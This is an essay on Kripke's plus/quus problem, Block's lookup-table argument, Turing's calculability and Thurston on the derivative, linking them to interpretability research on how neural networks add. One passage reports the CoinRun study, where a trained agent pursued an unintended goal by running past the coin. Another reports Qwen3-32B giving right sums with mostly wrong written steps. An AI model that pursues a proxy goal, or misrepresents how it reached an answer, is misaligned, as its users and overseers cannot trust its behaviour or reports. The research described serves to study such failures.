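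Kripke's own answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to the community. He accepts that no fact about the woman settles what she means, but holds that other people are entitled to say she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to know whether the grocer counts the same way. A person considered in isolation would have no such check, so whatever seemed right to her would be right.

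The best objection is that communities are finite too. Wright (1984) argues that the community does no better than the lone speaker on objective meaning. People have added only finitely many pairs of numbers, and a sceptic can define a function that matches addition on all of those pairs but differs on others. The instruction to say "she means addition" when her answers agree with ours is also a rule, so someone could follow it in a quus-like way. Community agreement explains how people notice and correct mistakes, including Smith's, but not why addition is the standard for sums that nobody will ever do.

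Some philosophers conclude that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact that we cannot explain in terms of anything else. Kripke admitted that this reply may be irrefutable, but he called it desperate because it leaves it a mystery how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums.

### Finite data and neural networks

Kripke's argument begins with the claim, which almost nobody disputes, that a finite list of inputs and outputs fits more than one function. This is much weaker than the sceptical claim that no fact of any kind settles which function someone means, because something other than the list, such as a mechanism or an intention, might still settle it.

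The weaker claim also applies to neural networks, because a network learns from a finite set of examples. In a well-known 2022 demonstration, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" both fitted every example. The network played well, but when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end of the level. Further tests with the coin in its usual place, however many, would not have revealed this.

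Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested addition itself. They took existing language models and trained each on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length. Then they tested it on sums of familiar lengths and on slightly longer ones, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. These are the results for the three models that did best on familiar lengths with ordinary training:

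| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct at familiar lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

The models had not simply memorised sums. There are so many pairs of 30-digit numbers that most of Lucie's test questions must have been new to it. It had learned something general that agreed with addition only up to about the length of its training examples, much as quus agrees with addition up to 57.

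It is less clear whether these models learned a definite rule other than addition. Barman and colleagues caution that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to apply the procedure for adding. Llama-3.2-1B might have a procedure that would work for 16 digits if it could keep track of them. As in Smith's case, the answers alone do not show whether the model follows a different rule or does addition badly, though they do show that the function it actually computes is not addition.

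Larger models can also give correct answers without correctly following the rule they were given. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a rule for adding one column at a time and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 answers came with a fully correct sequence of steps. A test that scored only the sums would have counted all 90 as successes. Some of the other 66 may contain only slips in writing out the steps.

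How a network extends its examples depends partly on its design. After ordinary training on numbers of up to 20 digits, Qwen3-0.6B got no sums with longer numbers right. When Barman and colleagues gave it extra information about which column each digit belongs to, it got 72.85% right when the numbers were one or two digits longer and 34.20% when they were three or four digits longer. The extra information included nothing about carrying, but it made the right continuation easier to learn. In Lewis's account, naturalness gives the right continuation its advantage, whereas here the advantage came from the engineers' choices.

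Barman and colleagues take these collapses to be what the plus/quus problem predicts. Underdetermination allows for them, but the sceptical claim does not predict any particular test score. Even if a network added thousand-digit numbers perfectly, the sceptic could still define a function that differs from addition on larger numbers. The experiments therefore support only the weaker claim.

Looking inside a network can reveal a difference that its scores barely show. Barman and colleagues trained a second version of Llama-3.2-1B with additional information about the numbers and additional training targets. At familiar lengths it got 97.69% of sums right, compared with 94.44% for the ordinary version. They then used a linear probe, a simple calculation that estimates a chosen property from a network's activations. In the ordinary version, at the point where the answer begins, the probe identified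 the last digits of the two numbers with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7%, where guessing would get about 10%. In the second version it identified the last digit of the sum with 84.8% accuracy. The 12.7% result does not prove that the ordinary version lacks the digit, because a linear probe finds only information that lies along a direction. The second version represented the digit more clearly but still had not mastered addition. It got only 26.65% of sums right at lengths one or two digits beyond the familiar ones, and 0.10% at greater lengths.

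A fuller account of the mechanism could show how the network would respond to inputs that nobody has tried, because once training has ended, the weights and the procedure for choosing each piece of text fix the output for every input the network can take. A network that computed quus would need a part that responds to whether a number is 57 or more. A researcher who found that part could predict the answer 5 to 68 + 57 without asking the question. One who accounted for the whole calculation and found no such part could rule quus out, which no list of smaller sums could do. Test cases can expose a rival rule only if someone includes an input on which it differs, as Langosco's group did by moving the coin.

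Even a complete account would leave one of Kripke's questions open. Wittgenstein remarks in section 193 that we treat a drawing of a machine as if its parts could move in only one way, and forget that real parts bend, break and melt. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display cannot show a sum that has more than eight digits. We can work out from its circuits exactly when it will fail, but not whether it is an adder with a small display or a faultless device for computing something else. We call it an adder because its makers built it to add. Similarly, whether the answer 5 would be a mistake depends on what the people who trained the network wanted it to do, and the sceptic can ask them what they meant by "add".

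## A lookup table that converses and networks that add: the same outputs from different processes

The sceptic can propose quus because every list of past sums is incomplete. But even a complete table, with the output a system would give for every input it could receive, would not reveal the mechanism, as with the two ways of sorting exam papers. Whether some concepts apply to a system may depend on its mechanism. The American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that intelligence is one of these concepts.

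### A machine that looks up its replies

Block was arguing against people who took intelligence to be nothing more than the ability to pass the Turing test. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought that defining intelligence this way made it depend too much on the judge. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

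Block therefore gave his opponents a better definition before attacking it. Under this definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He also let them assume a definition of "sensible" that doesn't mention intelligence.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a very large team with enough time could write down every one in which the second speaker always responds sensibly. He suggests that the team might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the finished list and does nothing but look up replies in it. If the interrogator types "Do you play chess?", the machine finds all the conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps "Not since my brother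 cheated". When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

The machine is intelligent by the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is clever.

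Block says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow intelligence from, because all it does is match strings. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, Martians who thought by quite different methods from ours could still be intelligent. Block claims only that looking up stored replies does not count, and he admits that he cannot say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

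*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine's list contains nothing about events after the team finished it, but Block had already pointed out that someone who has spent 25 years on a desert island doesn't know the news either. If the interrogator tells the machine what has happened, the list already contains a sensible response. The team should have left out any odd reply that a critic finds, so it is hard to see how behaviour alone could show that a complete machine lacks intelligence.

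### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

A keyboard with 50 characters allows 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, different strings of 100 characters, the length of an ordinary sentence. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves far too many conversations to store. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, that machine still has to store about 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

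A critic can therefore object that a machine that could never exist has no bearing on intelligence. Block answers that he is testing a definition, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute one. If someone defended the definition as a law of psychology instead, Block would reply that only physics prevents his machine from existing. In a universe where matter was infinitely divisible, the list might fit inside a head, and people there could have our psychology.

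To repair the behavioral account of intelligence, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that intelligence might be the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids a combinatorial explosion, in which each further remark multiplies the number of cases. This excludes the lookup table, but Block points out that it does so by setting a condition on the internal process. Dennett has therefore conceded the main point, that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

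Block is right about the definition, but the size of the table still matters as evidence. If a system talks sensibly for an hour with someone who can ask it anything, it cannot be consulting a complete list, because the list would not fit in the universe. It must be using a more compact process, and perhaps every process that is compact enough should be called intelligent. Block's argument does not refute this conjecture. He suggests only that a shorter list, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as an average person who gets bored and stops listening.

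His verdict is also less convincing for other processes. He thinks a computer that worked out your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body would not be intelligent, but he admits that he has only sketched an argument for this. It is much less obvious that such a machine would lack thought, since its calculation would reproduce every step your brain takes.

### Adding angles

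Other tasks have tables small enough to print. Addition modulo 12 is the arithmetic of a clock, where five hours after nine is two. To add two numbers modulo 12, we add them as usual, divide by 12 and keep the remainder. With inputs from 0 to 11, the complete table has 144 entries.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small neural networks to add modulo 59, which takes a table of 3,481 entries. A network could simply store a table of this size, but the networks they studied also gave the right answers for pairs they had not seen in training. They had learned some way of adding. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out one such method in 2023, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. With a modulus of 12, it works like this for 9 + 5:

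1. Place each number on a circle at 30 degrees times the number. This puts 9 at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees.
3. Find the number at that angle. The number at 60 degrees is 2.

The network represents each angle by two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. So 9 is the point (0, −1) and 5 is approximately (−0.87, 0.5). The network can then add the angles using two formulas from school trigonometry:

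cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 9 and 5 these give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees. The network scores each possible answer by how well its point lines up with this one. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Both formulas multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. An ordinary layer multiplies activations only by fixed weights, so it cannot do this directly. But transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, also have a component called attention, which multiplies information from one part of the input by amounts that can depend on other parts. The clock algorithm uses attention to multiply the coordinates.

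### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with its attention fixed, so that it could not multiply the inputs in this way. The network still arranged the numbers in circles and learned to add, but it used a method they call the pizza algorithm.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The average of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210 degrees, half of 420. The average of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies in the direction of 30 degrees. These directions are opposite, so both averages lie on the same line through the centre, as does the average of every other pair that adds up to 2. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, 15 degrees from the next, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the average is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

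To find the line, the network needs only absolute values, the sizes of numbers without their signs. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of x if one receives x and the other receives −x, each replaces a negative number with zero, and the next layer adds their outputs. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation. If the average is the point (x, y), the network computes a new point:

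first coordinate = |x| − |y|

second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 9 and 5, the new point is about (0.18, 0.35), at 63 degrees, and the closest number is 2, at 60 degrees. The formulas approximately double the angle, and they give the same result for both ends of a line because they don't depend on signs. The trained network uses a more complicated version of the same idea.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, so their average is the centre, which lies on all 12 lines. The average of 10 and 4 is also the centre, although 9 + 3 gives 0 and 10 + 4 gives 2, so no later step can recover the correct sum from the average. The clock algorithm avoids this problem because it adds the angles, and 270 and 90 degrees add up to 360 degrees, the position of 0.

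With a modulus of 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and their averages are so near the centre that a small error can put them on the wrong line. The trained network compensates by using several circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times the sequence of numbers winds around the circle. Numbers that are 26 apart are separated by 177 degrees on one circle but by only 116 degrees on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got them all right.

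### Telling the clock from the pizza

Both networks give the right answer to every sum, so Zhong and colleagues needed predictions on which the two algorithms differ. One concerns the effect of slightly changing one input's coordinates. The pizza algorithm starts by adding the inputs together, so a given small change has the same effect on a score whichever input receives it. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input generally depends on the value of the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention reached 99.37% and the network with ordinary attention reached 33.36%.

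The clock algorithm's score for the right answer should not depend on the distance between the inputs, while the pizza algorithm's should fall as the inputs move apart, because their average moves towards the centre. The pizza algorithm's score for 9 and 5 should be about half its score for 1 and 1, though both pairs add up to 2. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the distance completely determines the score, to 1. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

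They then kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared all the network's scores with a formula for each algorithm. They measured the fraction of variance each formula explained, where 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average and 1 means it is perfect. On the network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%.

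This is good evidence that the two networks work differently, and researchers obtained much of it without identifying what any single neuron does. Some of the evidence comes from the scores, which a table of final answers leaves out. If the scores count as outputs, the networks' outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than its exact steps, so "pizza" covers a group of mechanisms.

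Clock and pizza are not the only possibilities. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with different attention strengths and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention got stronger, possibly with hybrids in between. But only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later work.

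Some researchers think clock and pizza are the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one. This need not conflict with the findings of Zhong and colleagues, because whether two methods count as the same depends on how much detail we want, as with sorting exams by insertion or merging.

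### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when the pizza explanation fits better than the clock explanation, a third may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

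Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit that produces the behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count every activation above 0.2 as a 1, and AND if we count only those above 0.6. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if all the gates in the circuit were consistent with one another, but they still found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

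The alternative is to begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to work out OR and AND, then output 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. To test whether certain neurons hold the value of AND, a researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 1, records the activations of those neurons, and puts them into the network while it processes 1 and 0. In the algorithm, this swap would change AND from 0 to 1 and the output from 1 to 0. The network passes the test if its output changes in the same way. The share of swaps it passes is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

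The problem got worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

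XOR is an unusually weak test because its table has only four rows. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though with no clear further drop after four gates. The search for circuits was also lenient, because a circuit that computes XOR after researchers delete everything else may do little in the intact network. Some of the 85 might therefore fail a test of what the network relies on. Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since an explanation should not be rejected merely because it has one more neuron than another. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence.

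Another option is to accept several explanations if each one lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but it does not tell us which steps the network takes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if an algorithm and a network agree under all the corresponding interventions, their agreement does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

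### What happens when any translation is allowed

The swapping test belongs to causal abstraction, an approach that treats an algorithm as a simplified account of a network if corresponding changes to the two have matching effects. The test needs a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which in effect look for each variable along fixed directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require translations to be linear.

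Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that each layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's steps.

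If a layer still contains the whole input, an unrestricted translation can use it to calculate whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. When a researcher swaps one value for another, the translation can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the translation performed. The translation could even be an enormous lookup table, like Block's list of conversations.

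A proof that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained translations on real networks. One task was to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The smaller models never learned the task, but a flexible, non-linear translation could match the algorithm to them too. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

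A second task gives a network two pairs of items and asks whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. Here, a flexible translation scored over 80% on an untrained network. On a trained network, linear translations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables were harder to find there. With flexible translations, this difference disappeared.

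These results cast doubt on any claim that rests only on a high score with a flexible translation. A researcher can check for this problem by repeating the test on an untrained network, and distrusting the method if it does just as well there. Sutter and colleagues also found that a translation trained on sentences with some names had low accuracy on sentences with entirely different names. A translation that captured how a model keeps track of names should work for new ones.

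Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations if there is good reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. On the name task, linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, as we would expect if they detect something the model has learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although such representations do exist in some small networks. This is some support for linear translations, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

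*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations can link features that have no causal connection in the model. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Simple rotations of the activations are less prone to this, but on more demanding tasks they fail to find meaningful representations.

### Matching the intermediate steps

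If the right outputs are not enough, an explanation of a network should also get the steps right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation explanatorily faithful to a model, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the model's own. The paper contrasts this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs.

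The clock algorithm is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a pizza network, because both always give the correct sum. But it is not explanatorily faithful, because their intermediate steps differ. On a circle of 12 numbers, the clock algorithm sends 9 and 3 to the point at 0 degrees, and 10 and 4 to the point at 60 degrees. In a pizza network, the average of each pair is at the centre.

This definition is stricter than requiring the same outputs, but it still requires a translation. The clock explanation is about angles, and the model contains only lists of numbers, so somebody has to decide which numbers count as an angle. If any translation is allowed, the result Sutter and colleagues proved applies again, and almost any explanation can be made to match the model.

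Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, which they call its ur-explanation. The many rival explanations of XOR are compatible with this claim, because several explanations can pass the same tests when only one is correct. But they show that passing those tests would not be enough to identify the ur-explanation.

Matching every step of the network's computation isn't enough for understanding either, since an exact copy of the network would do that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect a good explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They use the term "explanatory optimism" for the further conjecture that such explanations exist for networks that generalise well.

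## Calculability and the derivative: what a formal definition captures and what it leaves to be explained

In 1936, Alan Turing gave an exact definition of calculability, a concept people had used for centuries without one. A function is calculable, in the sense he meant, if a person could work out its values by following a fixed method, without ingenuity or luck. Long division is such a method. Almost everyone now accepts Turing's definition, so it is a good test of how much a successful formal definition can do.

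### A person with pencil and squared paper

In "On Computable Numbers", Turing asks what a person does while calculating. She writes symbols on paper, which he imagines as a row of squares with one symbol in each. She can use only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. She can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Most people, for example, have to count the nines to tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

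She can also be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, since infinitely many would again include some that were too alike. For readers who found "state of mind" too vague, Turing offered a written note as a replacement. She could stop after any step and leave exact instructions for someone else to carry on.

What she does next depends only on her state and the symbols in front of her. Any step, however complicated it seems, breaks down into changing one symbol, shifting her attention a limited distance, or changing her state. A finite table of rules therefore describes her whole method, and a machine can follow the same table. Here is a table for adding 1 to a number, starting at its last digit:

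- If the square contains a digit from 0 to 8, replace it with the next digit and stop.
- If the square contains 9, replace it with 0, move one square to the left, and apply the rules again.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

With 299, these rules turn the last 9 into 0, then the other 9 into 0, then the 2 into 3, and leave 300. They work for a number of any length. (Kripke's sceptic could still ask what the person means by "left", but Turing was not trying to answer that kind of question.)

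The American logician Alonzo Church had already proposed a definition of calculability, using a notation he had invented for functions. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had a different one, which builds what logicians call recursive functions by applying fixed rules to simple functions such as "add 1". All three definitions pick out the same functions. Yet when Church suggested his to Gödel in about 1934, Gödel called it "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and at the time he doubted that his own covered every possible method. He thought it better to start with properties that everyone agrees calculation has and see what followed.

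Turing did roughly that without knowing of Gödel's suggestion, and Gödel was soon convinced. Turing's definition covered the same functions as Church's, so something else must have persuaded Gödel. Church could point out that every calculable function anyone had tried fitted his definition, but Turing could give a reason why nobody would ever find one that didn't.

### Carnap's four criteria

Turing's definition is the standard example of what Carnap called explication, the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. The similarity need not be perfect. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one because they could say more about the animals that remained.

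Turing's definition of calculability is close to the everyday concept, but it ignores limits on time and paper. It therefore includes multiplying two numbers of a trillion digits each, which nobody could finish. The definition is clearly exact, because following a table of rules requires no judgement. It is also simple, though Carnap ranked simplicity last among his criteria and used it mainly to choose between candidates that were otherwise equally good.

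The greatest gain was in fruitfulness. Before 1936, mathematicians could show that a problem had a method of solution by producing one, but they could not prove that none existed, because "method" was too vague to prove anything about. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed as a central problem how to decide whether an arbitrary formula of elementary logic is provable. Turing's definition let him prove that no table of rules can do this. By comparison, Suits's definition of playing a game excludes some nursery games and has not yet settled any question that people were asking before he wrote it.

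### A thesis or a theorem

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that Turing's definition of calculability is correct. Half of it is easy to justify, because a person with enough paper and patience can follow any table of rules. The other half is the claim that a table exists for every function a person could calculate by any method. What a person could calculate is an everyday concept, and a proof normally needs exact concepts. Turing wrote that all arguments for the thesis must in the end be "appeals to intuition".

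Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, thought this too modest and in 1980 called Turing's analysis the outline of a proof. He also extended it from people to machines, which may do many things at once. His principles include a limit on how fast a signal can travel inside a machine and a lower limit on the size of its parts. He proved that a machine that satisfies his principles can compute only functions that a Turing machine can compute.

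Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church’s Thesis*, say outright that they have proved it. They begin with postulates about any step-by-step method:

- The method moves from one state to the next in separate steps.
- Each state consists of objects and operations on them, and the method cannot depend on how somebody happens to represent the objects.
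- Each step depends on only a limited part of the state, and the limit is the same for every input.
- At the start, the only operations available are ones that are plainly calculable, such as adding 1.

Without the last postulate, a method could include "write down the correct answer" as a basic step. A method that satisfies all four postulates can compute only recursive functions.

A doubter can accept this theorem and still ask whether everything we would call a calculation satisfies the postulates, and no proof will answer that. But four small claims about calculation are easier to judge than one large claim about every function. The same doubt would apply to mathematics that nobody calls a thesis. The proof that a circle of radius r has area πr² relies on an exact definition of area, and no theorem shows that this definition matches what people meant by "area" before they had the definition.

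### When two methods are the same

The Church-Turing thesis identifies which functions a person can calculate, but not when two people are using the same method. An old way to find the largest number that divides both 48 and 18 is to keep subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. This gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Another way is to divide and keep the remainder. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is again 6. Textbooks call both methods Euclid's algorithm. The second takes fewer steps, but someone who does each division by repeated subtraction will do almost the same subtractions as in the first.

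Logicians can match an algorithm's steps as well as its outputs. According to a theorem that Dershowitz and Gurevich use, every classical algorithm has an equivalent among what they call abstract state machines, and the equivalent goes through the same states in the same order. But to apply the theorem to Euclid's algorithm, someone must first decide whether a division is one step or several.

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of traces, which are records of what happens when a program runs. Two differently written programs are the same algorithm if they have the same traces. The paper gives the example of two programs that return whichever truth value they receive. This definition has the same difficulty, because how it classifies Euclid's algorithm depends on whether a trace records remainders or individual subtractions.

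Blass and colleagues describe a gradual series of methods from insertion sort to merge sort. Any exact definition of sameness must either count these two as the same algorithm or draw a line somewhere between two almost identical methods. An explication may draw such a line, as the zoologists did with whales, but programmers have too many purposes for one line to suit them all. Sameness of algorithms therefore apparently depends on which formal system one chooses, unlike calculability, which Gödel remarked in 1946 is unusual in not depending on that choice.

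### Thurston's ways of thinking about the derivative

A student can know an exact, undisputed definition and still not understand the concept. The derivative of a function at a point is the rate at which its output changes there as its input changes. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), lists ways people think of it, including as a speed, the slope of a tangent, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and what the graph looks like under an ever more powerful microscope. He presents these as different ways of thinking, not as different logical definitions, and jokes about how long the list could get by skipping to number 37, which involves "Lagrangian sections" and "cotangent bundles".

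Take the function x² at the point 3, where the derivative is 6.

The logical definition of the derivative uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. For the function x², if the input changes from 3 to 3 + h, the output changes by (3 + h)² − 9 = 6h + h². Dividing by h gives 6 + h. Saying that the derivative is 6 means that we can bring this ratio within any tolerance of 6 by making h smaller than the tolerance, without making it zero.

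If a ball has rolled t² metres after t seconds, the derivative of that distance is the ball's speed. Between 3 and 3.1 seconds it rolls 0.61 metres, an average of 6.1 metres per second. Between 3 and 3.01 seconds the average is 6.01. At exactly 3 seconds the speed is 6 metres per second.

The derivative also gives the best straight-line estimate near the point. The estimate for 3.01² is 9 + 6 × 0.01 = 9.06, and the true value is 9.0601. When we move ten times closer to 3, the error becomes a hundred times smaller. If we replaced 6 with any other number, the error would eventually become only about ten times smaller.

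All three accounts agree on every function of one variable, but they make different things easy to see. Thinking of derivatives as rates makes it easier to understand the chain rule, the rule for a function applied to the output of another function. If one wheel turns twice as fast as a second, and the second turns three times as fast as a third, then the first turns six times as fast as the third. The logical definition is best for awkward cases. The function that removes a number's minus sign has no derivative at 0, because the ratio there is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. The straight-line account extends most readily to functions with several inputs. If the sides of a 3 by 5 rectangle grow by small amounts h and k, its area grows from 15 to about 15 + 5h + 3k, although no single speed or slope describes the change.

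Thurston observes that the differences between ways of thinking about the derivative begin to disappear once someone translates each into precise formal terms. A student who can recite the logical definition may therefore not realise that a speedometer shows a derivative.

Thurston's essay was a reply to the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn, who had warned against loosely argued mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget this. Thurston was also defending himself, because Jaffe and Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example, and he had never fully published the proof. Their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* suggests that he describes the kind of understanding a teacher might want to give students. This understates the value of that understanding, since mathematicians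 can also extend the straight-line account to functions of several inputs, where a single slope is not enough.

They have a better case on reliability. Thurston had cited the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993. Experts quickly believed it because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor did not close until September 1994. The experts were right about the ideas, but they could not have known from the ideas alone that the proof would survive.

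### A proof that checks every case

The proof of the four-colour theorem, by contrast, gave mathematicians certainty without the ideas they wanted. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, with the help of a computer, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour.

They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered one with as few regions as possible. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer checked that a smaller arrangement could replace it and that a four-colouring of the resulting map could be converted into a four-colouring of the original. The resulting map has fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it and therefore for the original, which contradicts the assumption.

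According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because it shifted trust from human readers to a machine. Thurston had explained the controversy differently. He thought that few people seriously doubted the result, and that people were unhappy because they still wanted to understand why it was true. Later events favour his reading. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check down to the rules of logic, which removed most of the remaining reasons for doubt. Yet many mathematicians would still like a proof that gives one reason why four colours suffice, instead of one that checks hundreds of cases separately.

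### Learning from formalisation

Gonthier regarded his work as more than checking. To put the theorem in a form a computer could follow, he had to replace pictures of maps with purely combinatorial objects, and he found new mathematics while doing so. In his 2008 account of the project, he wrote that formal proof compels us to understand why a proof works.

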